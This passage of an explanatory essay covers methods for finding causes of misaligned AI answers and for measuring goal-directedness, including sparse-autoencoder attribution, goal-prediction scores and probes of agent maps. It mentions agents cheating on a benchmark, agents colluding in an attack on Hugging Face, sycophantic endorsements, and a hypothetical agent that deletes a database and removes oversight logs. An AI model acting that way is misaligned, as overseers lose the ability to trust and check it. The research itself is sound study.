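If a model's written reasoning is missing or unreliable, researchers can look at its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. These are hard to interpret directly, so researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to describe each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. OpenAI's dictionaries typically contain about two million features. Many features respond to a recognisable topic or tone.

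OpenAI's researchers first used these features to compare a model before and after training that made it misbehave. They picked the features whose activity changed most, then *steered* models with each one by adding it to the activations or subtracting it while the model wrote. Another model graded the answers. If adding a feature makes bad answers more common and subtracting it makes them rarer, the feature probably helps cause them.

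Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe two weaknesses of this comparison. The features that change most need not be the ones that cause the bad answers, and an investigator may have no well-behaved version of the model to compare. Their newer method finds candidate features using only the misbehaving model. They chose prompts to which it sometimes gave a good answer and sometimes a bad one, and estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer:

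contribution ≈ (rise in the answer's log-probability per unit of the feature) × (the feature's activity − its average activity)

A feature scores highly only if it makes the answer more likely and is unusually active on that prompt. The features that contributed much more to the bad answers than to the good ones are the candidate causes. Removing two million features one at a time would take far too much computing, so the formula assumes that each feature's effect is linear. That assumption can fail, so the researchers then tested the top 100 features by steering.

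The researchers tried this method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and then begun to misbehave much more broadly. The other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, more of the top 100 features changed the behaviour when the researchers picked them with this method than when they used the older comparison.

The same feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the "provocative" feature, ranked first for both models. Adding it increased misaligned answers by 53% and unwanted endorsements by 40%. It responds most strongly to heated political writing, and the words most closely linked to it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable".

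This is good evidence about what causes the bad answers, but not that the model has a goal. The feature makes a model's writing more extreme on any subject. It does not direct the model toward an outcome that it would pursue another way if its first attempt were blocked. The failures could still easily be systematic, with certain prompts activating the feature and producing bad advice every time.

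Evidence of a goal would have to include an internal state that represents an outcome. Suppose investigators found where the disk-cleaning agent stores its target, changed it from 300 gigabytes to 500, and saw the agent keep deleting, by whatever means were available, until it had freed 500. That would show that the stored target directs its actions. Turning up a feature for urgency might also lead to more deletions, but they would not stop at any particular amount.

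### Predicting actions from an end

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) provides a numerical measure based on this idea.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see where it is. An observer with no theory about the mouse gives each direction a probability of 1/2. An observer who assumes that the mouse is after the cheese predicts a move towards it with probability *q*, and sets *q* to match how reliable the mouse is. The score is the average improvement in the logarithm of the predicted probability:

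score = average of ln(probability assuming the goal) − ln(1/2)

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best *q* is 0.8. The score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. The table applies the same formula to other mice and to a second possible goal, being on the left.

| What the mouse does | Score for the cheese | Score for being on the left |
|---|---|---|
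| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, but only by accident, so its score for the cheese is correctly zero. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that reliably reaches it, because the formula measures how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident.

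Unlike error-incoherence, this score depends on what the actions achieve. But it also averages over runs, so it can miss a rare directed act. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent must choose between deleting the database and clearing the caches, and it deletes the database in three out of 200 runs. Its score for keeping the database is 0.62 out of a maximum of 0.69, even if all three deletions were deliberate.

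MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure in a simulated world of 40 squares. When they made the target area larger, a perfect player scored lower on the measure, because many other ways of playing would also have reached the target. Reaching an easy target is therefore weak evidence that a system was aiming for it.

### Skill, effort and false maps

A mouse that scores 0.19 might have little interest in cheese or might have poor eyesight. To separate effort from skill, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

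goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, language models had to choose two blocks from a handful and build the tallest tower they could. They could measure the blocks only roughly, so measuring each one several times helped. The researchers tested the models separately on measuring, to work out how tall a tower each could build if it used its full ability. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 17.4 cm, and the model builds one of 16.2 cm. The model has gained 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.5.

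Most of the eight models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only partly. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

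Unused ability fits the hot mess view better than the view that capable AI pursues wrong goals. But the test measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measuring. A low score could therefore come from weak pursuit of the assigned goal or strong pursuit of another one. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to agents like those that spent days trying to cheat on a benchmark in July 2026.

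A system can also pursue its assigned goal with full effort and still fail because it has a false picture of the world. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by examining a model's behaviour together with its internal states. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, navigate to a goal square on grids with walls, then trained a small network, called a *probe*, to reconstruct the model's own map of the grid from its activations. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly.

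On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. The model may therefore have made many of its errors by pursuing the goal competently on an inaccurate map, as the disk-cleaning agent does when it misreads a folder name. But some of the matches must be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves. The researchers also have not established that the map causes the moves. Altering the activations in a single layer did not change the model's behavior, and they had to alter every layer at once to have an effect.

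Another probe predicted the model's next five moves before the model had written any reasoning. It got all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. That is far too unreliable for monitoring, but it suggests that activations contain some information about a plan before the model writes it down.

### A goal nobody has named

Arghal and colleagues also placed a useless key on some grids. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves on those grids were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. These moves could reflect a habit or a weak goal, but a test that measured only progress to the goal square would have counted them as ordinary errors.

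Someone has to propose a goal before any of these measures can be used. The mouse that always goes left looks aimless until an observer thinks to record which side it ends up on. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a score can be misleadingly low if nobody measured what the system was aiming at.

They offer a partial solution, a program that searches many possible goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour. The program can consider only outcomes that the investigators recorded. If the operator of the disk-cleaning agent records only free space and the state of the database, the program cannot reveal that the agent also removes the logs people use to check on it.

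Recording everything creates the opposite problem, because almost any behaviour will then fit some invented goal. Ten yes-or-no facts about the result allow 1,024 outcomes, and there are 2^1,024 ways to divide those into wanted and unwanted. If the system's own actions count as outcomes, any system that acts predictably gets a perfect score for wanting to do exactly what it did. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related point that a good fit shows only that behaviour matches some objective, not that the objective belongs to the agent.

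Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring systems on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. Such a test might show that a system is pursuing a goal without showing which one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures fail when goals are vague or several agents interact. Both conditions held in the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents' messages and reasoning revealed that some would sacrifice their own scores to help others.

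A candidate goal, whether it comes from a search or from written reasoning, should also predict what the system does in new situations. Even then, the result depends on which situations the experimenter tries. In the CoinRun tests, an experimenter who moved the coin but did not open the end wall would have identified the wrong goal.
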